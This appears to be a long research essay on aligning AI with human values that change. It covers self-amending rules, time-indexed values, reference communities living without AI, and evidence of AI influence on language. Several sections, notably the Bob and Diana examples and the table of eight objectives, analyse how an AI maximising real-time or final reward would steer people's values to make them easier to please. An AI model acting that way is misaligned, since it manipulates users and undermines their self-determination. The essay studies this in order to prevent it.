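People who adopt one of these rules may later want a different one, and then the rule has to judge its own replacement. Constitutions face the same problem when people use an amendment clause to amend that clause. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this is impossible, and the philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument as a deduction. Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it. The states use this clause to replace it with one that requires a national majority instead:

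1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, and from now on an amendment is valid if and only if a national majority approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid argument whose premises are consistent. The obvious reply is that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old clause must still be a premise of the argument that ends by rejecting it. His solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorizes changes to the amendment clause and that nobody can change, which is the hidden fixed target that the sceptic about anchors predicts.

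The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A "continuing" power can do anything except permanently limit itself, while a "self-embracing" power can do that too, but only once. For example, if the British Parliament's power is self-embracing, it could permanently abolish the House of Lords, but if its power is continuing, a later Parliament could always bring the Lords back.

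Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, doubts that this removes the contradiction, because permitting a contradictory act doesn't make it consistent. But he thinks the contradiction is harmless. Forty-seven of the 50 American states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down such a change. Building on Hart's theory of law, Suber concludes that a rule is law because a country's people and officials accept it as law, whether or not it follows logically from an earlier rule.

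So logic doesn't prevent a rule of change from licensing its own replacement. For an anchor this is only partly good news, because acceptance is one of the things that AI may have changed. The rules for legitimate change respond to the problem in different ways:

- Ammann's two tests can disagree. A population might freely decide to let AI shape its values from now on, with no way back. The test of self-determination seems to allow this, like a self-embracing power. The test of changing course forbids it, like a continuing one.
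- If Callard's later self has authority over rules too, the people who judge the new rule are those who have already come to accept it.
- Kanwal and Tran keep their constraints outside the person's preferences, so the people the AI influences can't change them, but the designers can. If the constraints were part of those preferences, the endorsement test would judge the new constraints by the preferences that contain them.
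- Participants in a moral graph could vote on whether a new meaning of "wiser" is wiser than the old one. They would have to use the old meaning to decide, and after that they could no longer use it to check the decision.

One precaution is to require any new rule to pass under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose patients decide by simple majority how an assistant may treat them, and 55 per cent want to raise the threshold to two thirds so that nobody can easily undo their earlier decisions. Their proposal passes under the old rule but fails under the new one, so the precaution blocks it. It is much less useful against a change that makes later changes easier. If the threshold is two thirds and 70 per cent want to lower it to a simple majority, the proposal passes under both rules, even if the assistant is the reason they want it.

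Suber also argues that law can't tolerate a rule that nobody may ever change. People have written such rules, but later generations can stop accepting them, and courts have typically approved the changes. Such changes are possible because people carry out the rules and can change their minds. An AI system won't stop enforcing a rule just because the public no longer accepts it, unless somebody has designed it to, so a limit that would eventually fail in law could be permanent if an AI enforced it. This is a strong reason for a rule of change for AI to grant only a continuing power, which lets people replace anything except their ability to reverse the replacement. That ability would be a very small fixed target, and it would protect only people who still wanted to use it.

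## Whose values count: present people, future people or a snapshot

Whether people want to undo a change in their values depends on when you ask them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* begins with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. To serve Alice's values, the assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier values or her later ones. If it has spent the time in between soothing her worries about her health, it has also helped to change her values.

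A dynamic target therefore needs time-indexing, which means specifying whose values count and at what time. Developers make this choice even if they never think about it. For example, if they update a system every week to match its users' latest ratings, they put last week's values ahead of the values those users held a year ago and the values of people not yet born.

### Desires people have lost and desires they expect

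Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether you have any reason to fulfil a desire you no longer have. Some desires apply only while you still have them. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably mean only if you still feel like it then. Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines that saving Venice is one of his strongest desires for fifty years, and that he pays into a fund for it throughout, then loses interest because of a new passion. If all the desires of a lifetime count equally, except that longer-lasting ones count for more, he should keep paying even though he no longer cares about Venice.

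Parfit also writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. He has since lost that desire, though he still thinks poetry matters just as much. Most of us would find it hard to believe that his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. But Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we have stopped caring about.

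Future desires are no easier to weigh. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to weigh both sets of values equally, he shouldn't sign petitions that might embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks equal weighting is clearly irrational here, because the young man would have to give as much weight to what he finds worthless as to what he believes in. In Parfit's view, when desires rest on value judgements, people should give priority to the values they now accept.

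Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this. If you can already predict a particular wiser conclusion, you have in effect reached it. If you expect your judgement to get worse, your past values deserve more weight. Parfit gives the example of poets who pick worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

This is better advice for a person than for an AI that serves one. The young man can only act on the values he now believes in. An AI that serves whatever he values at each moment can also steer him toward values that are easier to satisfy.

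### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people choose on behalf of all their selves. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parents often come to value time with their child above time with friends. The proposal is to score each possible outcome by a weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U on the right is how much one past, present or future self values the outcome, and the weights α add up to 1. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares the weights to moral duties. Your future selves should get some weight because your decision affects them, and your past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices that put you where you are.

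One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values making her own decisions enough to find police work frustrating, but police training would probably teach her to value conformity more. With invented numbers, she might now rate conservation work at 7 and police work at 4. She would still rate conservation work at 7 after choosing it, but she would rate police work at 7.5 after joining the police. In a weighted average of her present and future ratings, police work then scores higher only if her future self's ratings get more than six sevenths of the weight.

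The weights matter a great deal, and so does the fact that Aneri's choice determines which future self's values count. When an AI makes the choice, it can create a future self who will approve of that choice.

### Eight ways to serve someone whose values change

Carroll and colleagues state this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. Their version adds the person's state of mind, which includes moods and beliefs as well as values. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change both the state of mind and the situation.

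A person can judge every step from any state of mind, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, they can object today to something they would welcome after being manipulated. A case is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next round, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores a round with conspiracy theories at −100 and a round without them at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores a round with them at 100 and a round without them at −100.

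An AI could add up the scores Bob would give at the time of each round. Over two rounds, conspiracy theories total 0 (-100, then 100), while doing nothing totals 20. Over three rounds the totals are 100 and 30, and over five they are 300 and 50. An AI that maximizes this sum will convert Bob if it plans at least three rounds ahead. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases with two possible selves and no way back. If the changed self can get a higher average score than the original self ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

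Adding up scores as the person gives them is only one of eight objectives in the paper:

| Objective | Whose values score each step | What the AI does to ordinary Bob over five rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that step | Converts him | Rewards turning people into selves who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
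| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the first values, even bad ones |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have existed at that step if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that step, but the AI must leave the course of the person's values as it would have been | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
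| Myopic reward | The self at that step, with no planning beyond it | Leaves him alone | Misses harm that appears later, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self whose values somebody has declared correct | Depends on the self | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

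A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time uses something like real-time reward, and coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the same problem about nudges. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew uses the weighted sum to look for a better test than later approval.

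The weighted sum wouldn't reliably protect Bob, though. Over five rounds, ordinary Bob scores conversion at −500, the conspiracy theorist he would become scores it at 500, and doing nothing scores 50. The AI converts him if the later self gets more than 55 per cent of the weight. If the later self feels ten times as strongly, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Putting all selves on a common scale could stop the most fervent from winning, but somebody has to choose the scale.

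### Derek and Diana

Initial reward seems safe because the AI is judged by the values Bob starts with, so it gains nothing by pleasing a later Bob with different values. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep him that way, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him again. Regular retraining may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, the AI will learn the same values again.

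Initial reward can also drive people away from the values it is meant to serve. The paper adapts Parfit's poet into Derek, whose greatest ambition is to write poetry even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, so his AI motivates him to start. He hates living as a poet and scores each round at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted this. Natural shifts reward has the same result because it uses the values Derek would have had without the AI, and he would still have longed to be a poet.

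A third case has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both. The cases differ in facts the scores leave out, such as whether conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for Diana.

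Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has picked an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function, provided that each situation includes a record of everything that has happened so far. A sceptic about anchors could correctly say that, in this sense, every dynamic target is a fixed target one level up. But real-time reward and initial reward are both fixed in this sense, and they treat Bob in opposite ways.

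### Why "better than inaction" often means inaction

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It limits the AI to policies that every possible self finds at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The AI could still influence people, as a tutor or a therapist does, but only if all their possible selves find this no worse than being left alone.

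Such agreement is rare. Ordinary Bob scores each round of conspiracy theories 110 lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that includes even one. Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge. Each additional self a person might become adds another possible veto. If each self had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting some action, ten selves would all accept it 35 per cent of the time, and fifty selves about half a per cent of the time.

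The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist, because it covers everyone the AI could turn a person into. Suppose Bob's AI could show him a reliable news report that he would like but a conspiracy theorist would hate. The rule forbids this as well, even if Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist unless the AI made him one. The paper suggests that if an AI can do nothing that is clearly good by every self's standards, its developers should ask whether to build it.

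Inaction is also hard to define. Under the paper's definition, an AI influences someone if their values develop differently than they would have if the AI had always done nothing. But a recommender system has to show people something, and whatever it shows may influence them. For someone who has relied on an assistant for years, its silence would be a big change. The definition can also miss influence that several systems share. If a person would otherwise have switched to a rival assistant with the same slant, neither assistant counts as influencing them, however much the two together have changed the person's values.

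The paper mentions that reward functions could be extended to score changes from one state of mind to another, so that Bob could object to the conversion itself. Kanwal and Tran's constraints on a person's whole path do something similar. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes role-based norms, which deal better with Bob and Diana because a good trainer nudges people to exercise and a good news service doesn't make them conspiracy theorists. But people's idea of a good trainer changes too, so developers would still have to decide which year's idea to use.

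### Why even a snapshot is blurred

These objectives all depend on being able to find out what someone values at a given moment. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's moral answers are over a few days. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

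Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which spanned up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They changed it least when nearly everything favoured one patient, and more when there were several considerations on each side.

This makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If people depart from their usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, 32 per cent of their answers will differ between two surveys (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if nobody's values have changed. If they do so 6 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent will differ. Someone comparing answers from before and after a year of AI use could easily mistake these random differences for drift.

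Asking the same question several times helps. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers matches the usual one 94 per cent of the time. But not all the changes were random. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them or just got tired, and their choices alone don't show which. The least stable participants' early answers also went out of date surprisingly fast, and models trained on those answers made more errors as time passed.

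### From one person to many generations

Parfit describes a sceptical argument that starts with one person's changing values and extends to other people's. It may seem arrogant to assume that your present values are more likely to be right than your past or future ones, and it is just as arrogant to assume that they are more likely to be right than a stranger's. If the argument works, you should give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as you are, including some people who haven't been born yet.

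Carroll and colleagues think their model could also cover a society, with each reward function representing what its members collectively want at a given time. Present people then correspond to the initial self and future people to the final self. But a society differs from a single person in two important ways. Unlike Alice, who remembers wanting to eat well, people born in 2060 will never have held the values of 2026. Present choices also affect who will be born, whereas Alice will exist whatever her assistant does.

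The second difference creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Pettigrew illustrates it with Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. She currently thinks it much better to wait. If she conceives now anyway, she will probably love her child, prefer that child to any healthier one she might have had, and be glad she didn't wait, but this later preference is a poor reason to conceive now.

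A generation raised with AI may be glad of it. If present people had chosen differently, other people would have been born, with other values, and they might have been just as glad of how they were raised. So future people's approval is weak evidence for a policy that shapes what they approve of.

Future people's values can still dominate a calculation. Imagine ten generations of equal size, including the present one. Present people score keeping their major decisions at 10 and leaving them to software at −10. If people keep making the decisions, later generations also score this at 10, and the total is 100. If software takes over, later generations grow up with it in charge and score that at 12.5, so the total is 102.5. The handover wins despite the strong objections of everyone now alive, because the later generations it produces would be slightly more content than those who would otherwise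 exist. If the total also rose with the number of people, a policy could win by producing more people who like it. Parfit concluded that when we consider future generations, it is very hard to avoid disturbing conclusions.

Counting only present people avoids this, but "present" can mean two things. If it means whoever is alive when the AI acts, this is the same as real-time reward. Each generation's values count only once it has grown up, so a system does best if the next generation is easy to satisfy. If "present" means people alive on a particular date, it is a snapshot. Future people must then live with a target they had no part in choosing, and present people have no special claim to be right.

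A snapshot of people's values from before chatbots were widely used is safe from their influence, but like the 1950 meaning of the European Convention, it leaves new questions open. Somebody would have to infer the missing answers from old surveys, and might well use an AI to do it, which could bring AI influence back in.

A dated record of people's values may be more useful for comparison than as a target. Developers could serve people's current values and investigate where these differ from the record. Future people would then be free to change their minds, and they would have a reason to ask how that happened. The record wouldn't show how values would have changed without AI, so some researchers look to real communities for a baseline.

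### How static alignment can hold values back

Tomašev and colleagues show what can go wrong if AI systems hold on to the past while conditions change. They simulated 1,000 people with personal assistants, using the loop equations plus additions such as the influence of friends. As before, a is the strength of the AI's influence, b is how fast it learns, and E is the set of values that suits current conditions. In "static" alignment, a stays constant, but the AI keeps learning.

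When E moves steadily, each person ends up following it at a constant distance:

distance = speed of E × (a + b) / (b × pull toward E)

With the earlier rates of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a pull of 0.1, and E moving by 0.01 per round, the person ends up 0.4 behind E. Without the AI's influence, they would be only 0.1 behind. If the AI learned three times as fast, the person would be 0.2 behind.

A true snapshot, in which b is zero, is worse. If the AI's picture stays at 0 while E moves to 1 and stops there, the person gets only as far as 0.25, because the AI pulls three times as hard as E does.

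After a sudden change in E, people took longer to recover when the AI's influence was stronger. In a run with an extreme change, people with a = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a = 0.5 remained badly adapted. The badly adapted people also kept using their assistants, because people in the model give up on an assistant that misreads their values, and these assistants represented their outdated values very accurately.

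The delay can spread to institutions, an effect the paper calls double stagnation. Suppose E moves toward the population's average values at a rate of 0.1 while outside events push it forward. If the AI has no influence, then with the rates above, E advances at half the speed it would have if it ignored public opinion. With the AI's influence, it advances at a fifth of that speed.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's influence and speeding up its learning whenever someone's values are far from E. If only the influence changes, the AI keeps its outdated picture of the person's values and later pulls the person back toward it. But the AI would need to know how far the person is from E, and if it could measure that, it would already have the external anchor it needs. They admit that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals.

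They also relate their result to Pettigrew's weights. An AI that learns only from people's past preferences gives all the weight to their past selves and none to their future ones. That is a fair criticism of the AI in their model, but Bob's case shows the danger of correcting the imbalance by serving a future self whom the AI can choose.

The finding depends heavily on the assumption that E moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if it doesn't, attachment to past values might protect people from some catastrophic changes. The model also assumes that people adjust their values smoothly, so nobody reacts against their assistant. The population has no births or deaths, so the results apply within a generation and not to children who never held the older values. Everyone in the simulations has an AI, so their values can't be compared with those of people without one.

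## Communities that live without AI as a point of comparison

A developer who finds that users' values have changed since 2022 can't tell how much of the change AI caused, because the same years brought wars, elections and rising prices. Comparing users with a reference population, a group little touched by AI, could help. If both groups came to care less about privacy, AI probably wasn't the main cause, but if only the users did, it may well have been.

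A community that lives without AI would have an unusual advantage as an anchor, because its members could keep changing their minds without the feedback loop between humans and AI causing those changes.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) gives a small example of how a comparison can reveal a shift in people's standards. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI-generated ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But the raters also scored one unchanged human-written idea both times, and its rating rose by 0.44 points. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the AI ideas' improvement disappeared. The raters' standards had shifted, which the researchers could not have detected from the AI ideas alone.

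### Parts of a proposal

Nobody seems to have published a developed plan for keeping communities free of AI in order to compare their values with everyone else's, though a few papers contain parts of one.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index of how far culture remains under human control. One part of it is a ratio, capped at 1, of the diversity of AI-generated culture to the diversity of what people in the same country produce. Suppose people write songs in eight equally common styles and AI writes them in four. Sahoo measures diversity by entropy, which is 3 for people and 2 for AI, so the ratio is 0.67. If people then imitate the AI until they too use only four styles, the ratio rises to 1, even though human culture has become less diverse. Sahoo concedes that AI may erode the human baseline and would have citizens' assemblies reset the standard. A separate population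 living without AI would give the assemblies a point of comparison for doing so.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulate 1,000 people in three groups. One group starts without AI. In the second, a tenth of members use AI to help with their own work, and in the third, a tenth let it do most of the work. People tend to copy the methods of anyone more skilled than themselves. Letting AI do the work helps at first, but it makes everyone's work more alike, which slows later progress. The more modest use of AI prevails when people have 85 per cent of their contacts within their own group, but the heavier use prevails when everyone mixes freely.

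Zhong and colleagues want boundaries between groups to protect variety, not to provide a comparison. Both ways of using AI do better than using none, so members of their AI-free group take it up, and the group would make a poor comparison. A real community would need some reason to stay without AI while its neighbours did better with it.

Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence need a baseline, so they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. Communities without AI would similarly provide a baseline of real people, replacing the formal models' imagined case in which the AI does nothing.

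### Experiments in which people gave a technology up

In an experiment with about 1,700 Facebook users, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news and scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarization. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) A much larger study before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found effects on polarization close to zero. So the result of even a careful experiment may not hold two years later.

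The nearest equivalent for AI is a study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked 36 services in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. The difference was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended, when everyone could use AI again. Most participants had used AI for practical tasks, not company, but some who gave it up took their questions to relatives and colleagues instead.

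These results are fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the other group, though correcting for this gave similar estimates. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days had used AI during that time. The study admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. It measured loneliness and well-being, not values.

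A more basic limitation of abstention is that it shows what AI is doing to people now, but not necessarily what it has already done. In the loop equations without an outside point, the person started at 0 and settled at 0.75. If they then give up the AI, they stay at 0.75 because nothing pulls them back. A researcher who surveyed them before and after they gave it up would find no change and might conclude that the AI had never influenced them. Only someone who had never used it would still be at 0. Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming scarce, which makes it harder to study AI by introducing it to new users.

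Some companies have kept a comparison group for years. When Twitter began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, it left 1 per cent of its users with a chronological feed. In 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group, which had nearly two million daily accounts, to study the ranking's political effects. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking increased the mainstream right's reach more than the mainstream left's.

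But the users Twitter left out of algorithmic ranking still read posts by people whose own feeds were ranked. The comparison therefore shows what the algorithm did to one person's feed, but not what it did to the whole conversation. Likewise, someone who avoids AI is still exposed to its influence if their friends, teachers and newspapers all use it. To find out what the loop does to shared values, researchers need to study whole communities that live without AI.

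### What the Amish do

The Amish are a Christian group of more than 400,000 people in the United States and Canada, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. Groups of 40 to 50 families meet twice a year to decide whether to change their rules, according to the Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish*. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems, who studied them for three years, found that they care a great deal about what a device would do to the community and little about how it works.

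In one settlement, about a hundred construction crews needed to make calls from the road, but ministers worried about private texting and pornography. The answer was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and is powered by a car's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, can't send texts, and lets the rest of the crew hear every call.

Jameson Wetmore, who has studied the Amish, told Quartz that they watch what a new technology does to everyone else before deciding whether to adopt it. The rest of America is thus already their comparison group. A reference population living without AI would reverse the comparison, letting people who use AI see how it may have changed them.

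Amish communities aren't free of AI. Ethics Alarms (2026), a blog, quotes a magazine report on Amish businesses in Holmes County, Ohio, that use generative AI. One owner, who is also a minister, had ChatGPT write a Valentine's note to his wife, according to the journalist Harrison Dupré. The website Amish America describes others who reach ChatGPT by telephone. Church rules are an unreliable guide to which technology members use, since Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones that their church forbade.

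The variation among Amish churches could itself be useful, because researchers could compare churches that admit AI with churches that don't. There are about 2,600 Amish churches, according to the magazine report, and each makes its own decisions. The two groups would have much the same religion, language and schooling. The churches that admit AI probably held somewhat different values beforehand, but they would differ much less from the other churches than the Amish do from people in Chicago.

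### Text from before chatbots

Archives cost less to study than living communities. Books, letters, web pages and surveys from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 record what people said without its help. Text free of AI writing is already getting harder to find. In 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often words occur in dozens of languages, because AI-generated text had polluted its sources.

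Text is an indirect record of values, and people who publish are not typical. If people seem to write more about balance and less about duty in 2026 than in 2015, they may have changed their minds, or a language model may have written much of the later text. Repeating an old survey avoids this problem, provided that people rather than language models answer it. But neither archives nor surveys can replace people who lived through the same years without AI.

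### How many communities it would take

Suppose we want to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in some value. This is small, but it would raise the share of people above the old average from 50 to 54 per cent. By the usual standards, which allow a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is:

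2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 1,568, or about 1,600

This sample size assumes that everyone's answers are independent, but people in the same community resemble one another, so each additional neighbour adds less information. If the correlation between two members' answers is 0.05 and each community has 200 people, we have to multiply the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95. That makes about 17,500 people in each group, or 88 communities without AI and 88 with it.

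| People in each community | People needed per group | Communities needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,500 | 111 |
| 200 | 17,500 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 81,500 | 82 |

Using larger communities hardly helps, because at least 80 are needed however large they are. A single AI-free town of 20,000 people would therefore be nearly useless as evidence. Surveying everyone before the start would reduce the number of communities needed, because a community's earlier average predicts much of its later one.

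### What the school bans could show

In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The bans affect hundreds of thousands of children, so they seem like an ideal natural experiment.

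In this calculation, however, they count as only two communities. Suppose that events peculiar to one district, such as a teachers' strike, account for just 1 per cent of the variation in students' answers. A district's average would then typically be off by 0.1 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to AI, which is as large as the shift we want to detect. Surveying more students doesn't reduce this error.

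New York offers a better comparison because its ban stops before high school. Researchers could survey eighth and ninth graders there and see whether the difference between their answers has changed more since the ban than the same difference in Chicago. But they would need answers from before the ban, which exist only if somebody happened to collect them at the time. A school district also has little control over what children do at home, where they are more likely to ask a chatbot about personal matters, such as their parents, than about schoolwork. Researchers may therefore learn something about schoolwork from the bans, but probably very little about values.

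Los Angeles could still turn its moratorium into a proper experiment by lifting it in schools at different times, in random order. Its hundreds of schools would be enough for this.

### Leaks and differences that were there already

AI influence would reach a reference community through trade, news and visiting relatives. Researchers have trouble keeping AI out of even short experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology and chemistry, describes how testers limit the comparison group to "2023 level online resources" because search engines now include AI. A village can't enforce that kind of limit for ten years the way a laboratory can for an afternoon.

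Some leakage is tolerable. If half of AI's influence reaches the communities that live without it, a true shift of 0.1 appears as a gap of 0.05, so any gap researchers find is a minimum estimate of the true shift. But they would need four times as many people to detect the smaller gap, or about 350 communities in each group, and finding no gap would prove little.

The comparison can also overstate AI's effect on people's values. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who know they are in the group without AI may try harder to prove they can manage. Similarly, a community that took pride in living without AI might come to value independence more than it otherwise would have. Some of the difference between its values and everyone else's would then come from that pride rather than from AI's effect on everyone else.

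Communities that choose to avoid AI also differ from others before they start. According to the website Peaceful Societies, the Amish use or avoid technologies to keep themselves apart from the majority society, so their wish for separation came before any particular rule. Comparing changes over time instead of levels removes some of this difference, and a lottery would remove more. Organizers could recruit 176 communities willing to live either with or without AI and choose at random which half goes without it. The result would strictly apply only to communities willing to enter such a lottery, but it would show how AI had affected them.

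### Whether any baseline is natural

Suppose the experiment works and shows that after ten years, people in the communities with AI are less likely to believe that children have a duty to care for their parents at home. Their assistants may have given them one-sided arguments, or may have helped exhausted carers see that their families were exploiting them. The survey results would be the same in both cases, just as the scores for Bob and Diana are the same in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

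A defender can reply that the comparison is only meant to show where drift may have occurred. People from the two kinds of community could then meet without AI and explain their reasons to each other. If the carers' reasons persuaded people who had never used an assistant, the carers' new view would have some support that didn't depend on AI. If the reasons persuaded nobody, that would be a reason to suspect the view, but not proof against it, since people also reject good arguments.

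The reference communities' values wouldn't be the ones people would have had if nobody had invented AI. In 2040, these communities would still live in a world where AI had changed prices, jobs and laws, and they would know that they were unusual. Even before AI, other influences shaped people's values.

There is probably no natural baseline, but the comparison may only need people whose values AI has influenced much less, just as a second witness is more useful if they haven't been copying the first. Several different comparison groups would be better still. Some communities could do without AI altogether, some could use it for work but not for advice, and some could use models from an unrelated developer. If values changed only where people asked AI for advice, we would learn much more about the cause than we could from any single group.

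### Consent and the right to leave

The people in a reference population would give up the benefits of AI largely for the sake of everyone else. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent a condition of medical experiments. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that social media and AI now constantly experiment on the public without comparable checks. By that argument, people who live with AI could be seen as the real experimental subjects, and nobody asked for their consent either, which is a reason to ask both groups.

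Children raised in a community that lives without AI, unlike the adults, can't consent to living that way. The Amish partly solve this problem by baptizing people only when they are old enough to choose, usually between 16 and 23. Leaving after that can be very hard, and Ems writes that being shunned after excommunication can be devastating. Members of a reference population would need to be able to leave without losing their families.

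That right creates a problem for the comparison. Suppose half the members of a community would like to use AI, and 5 per cent of them leave each year, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. After twenty years, only about 30 per cent of those who remain would like to use AI, even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can correct for this by continuing to survey people who leave and counting them with the community they started in. Many of them will by then be using AI, which makes the measured gap smaller, but departures will no longer look like a change in values.

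Communities will also give up more by abstaining as hospitals and employers come to rely on AI. Zhao and colleagues think giving it up completely is unlikely to be practical or desirable even for individuals. It would be fairer to ask communities to avoid only AI that converses and gives advice, which is probably the kind most likely to change their values, and let them keep using medicines that AI helped design.

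Communities could also join a waiting list and adopt AI in random order over ten years, so that none would have to live without it permanently. But the comparison would end when the last community adopted AI, and some changes in values may take a generation to appear.

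## How far AI influence reaches the judgments that anchors rely on

Much of the disagreement about anchors is over how deeply AI influences people's judgments. If AI only changes people's wording, or their views on policies they had never thought much about, they can correct any bad influence with their deeper judgments, as coherentists recommend, and setting up communities without AI would be excessive. But if AI also changes the judgments people use when they reflect, deliberate in an assembly or decide a court case, those procedures may pass on its influence instead of correcting it.

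AI influence can reach four depths: wording, opinions on particular issues, moral judgments, and values. It can last minutes, weeks, or years. Even a brief influence can matter, because a judge or an assembly member may take only an afternoon to make a decision that binds people for decades.

### Wording

The best evidence of widespread influence concerns word choice. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words common in its output, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". In a separate experiment with 496 people, participants picked up a chatbot's words in a brief chat and still used them after an unrelated task.

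Writing has also become more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, texts of each type varied less in complexity. This suggests a link to AI but doesn't establish one, because the abstracts were already becoming more alike before the release, and for news articles the amount of AI writing didn't predict the change.

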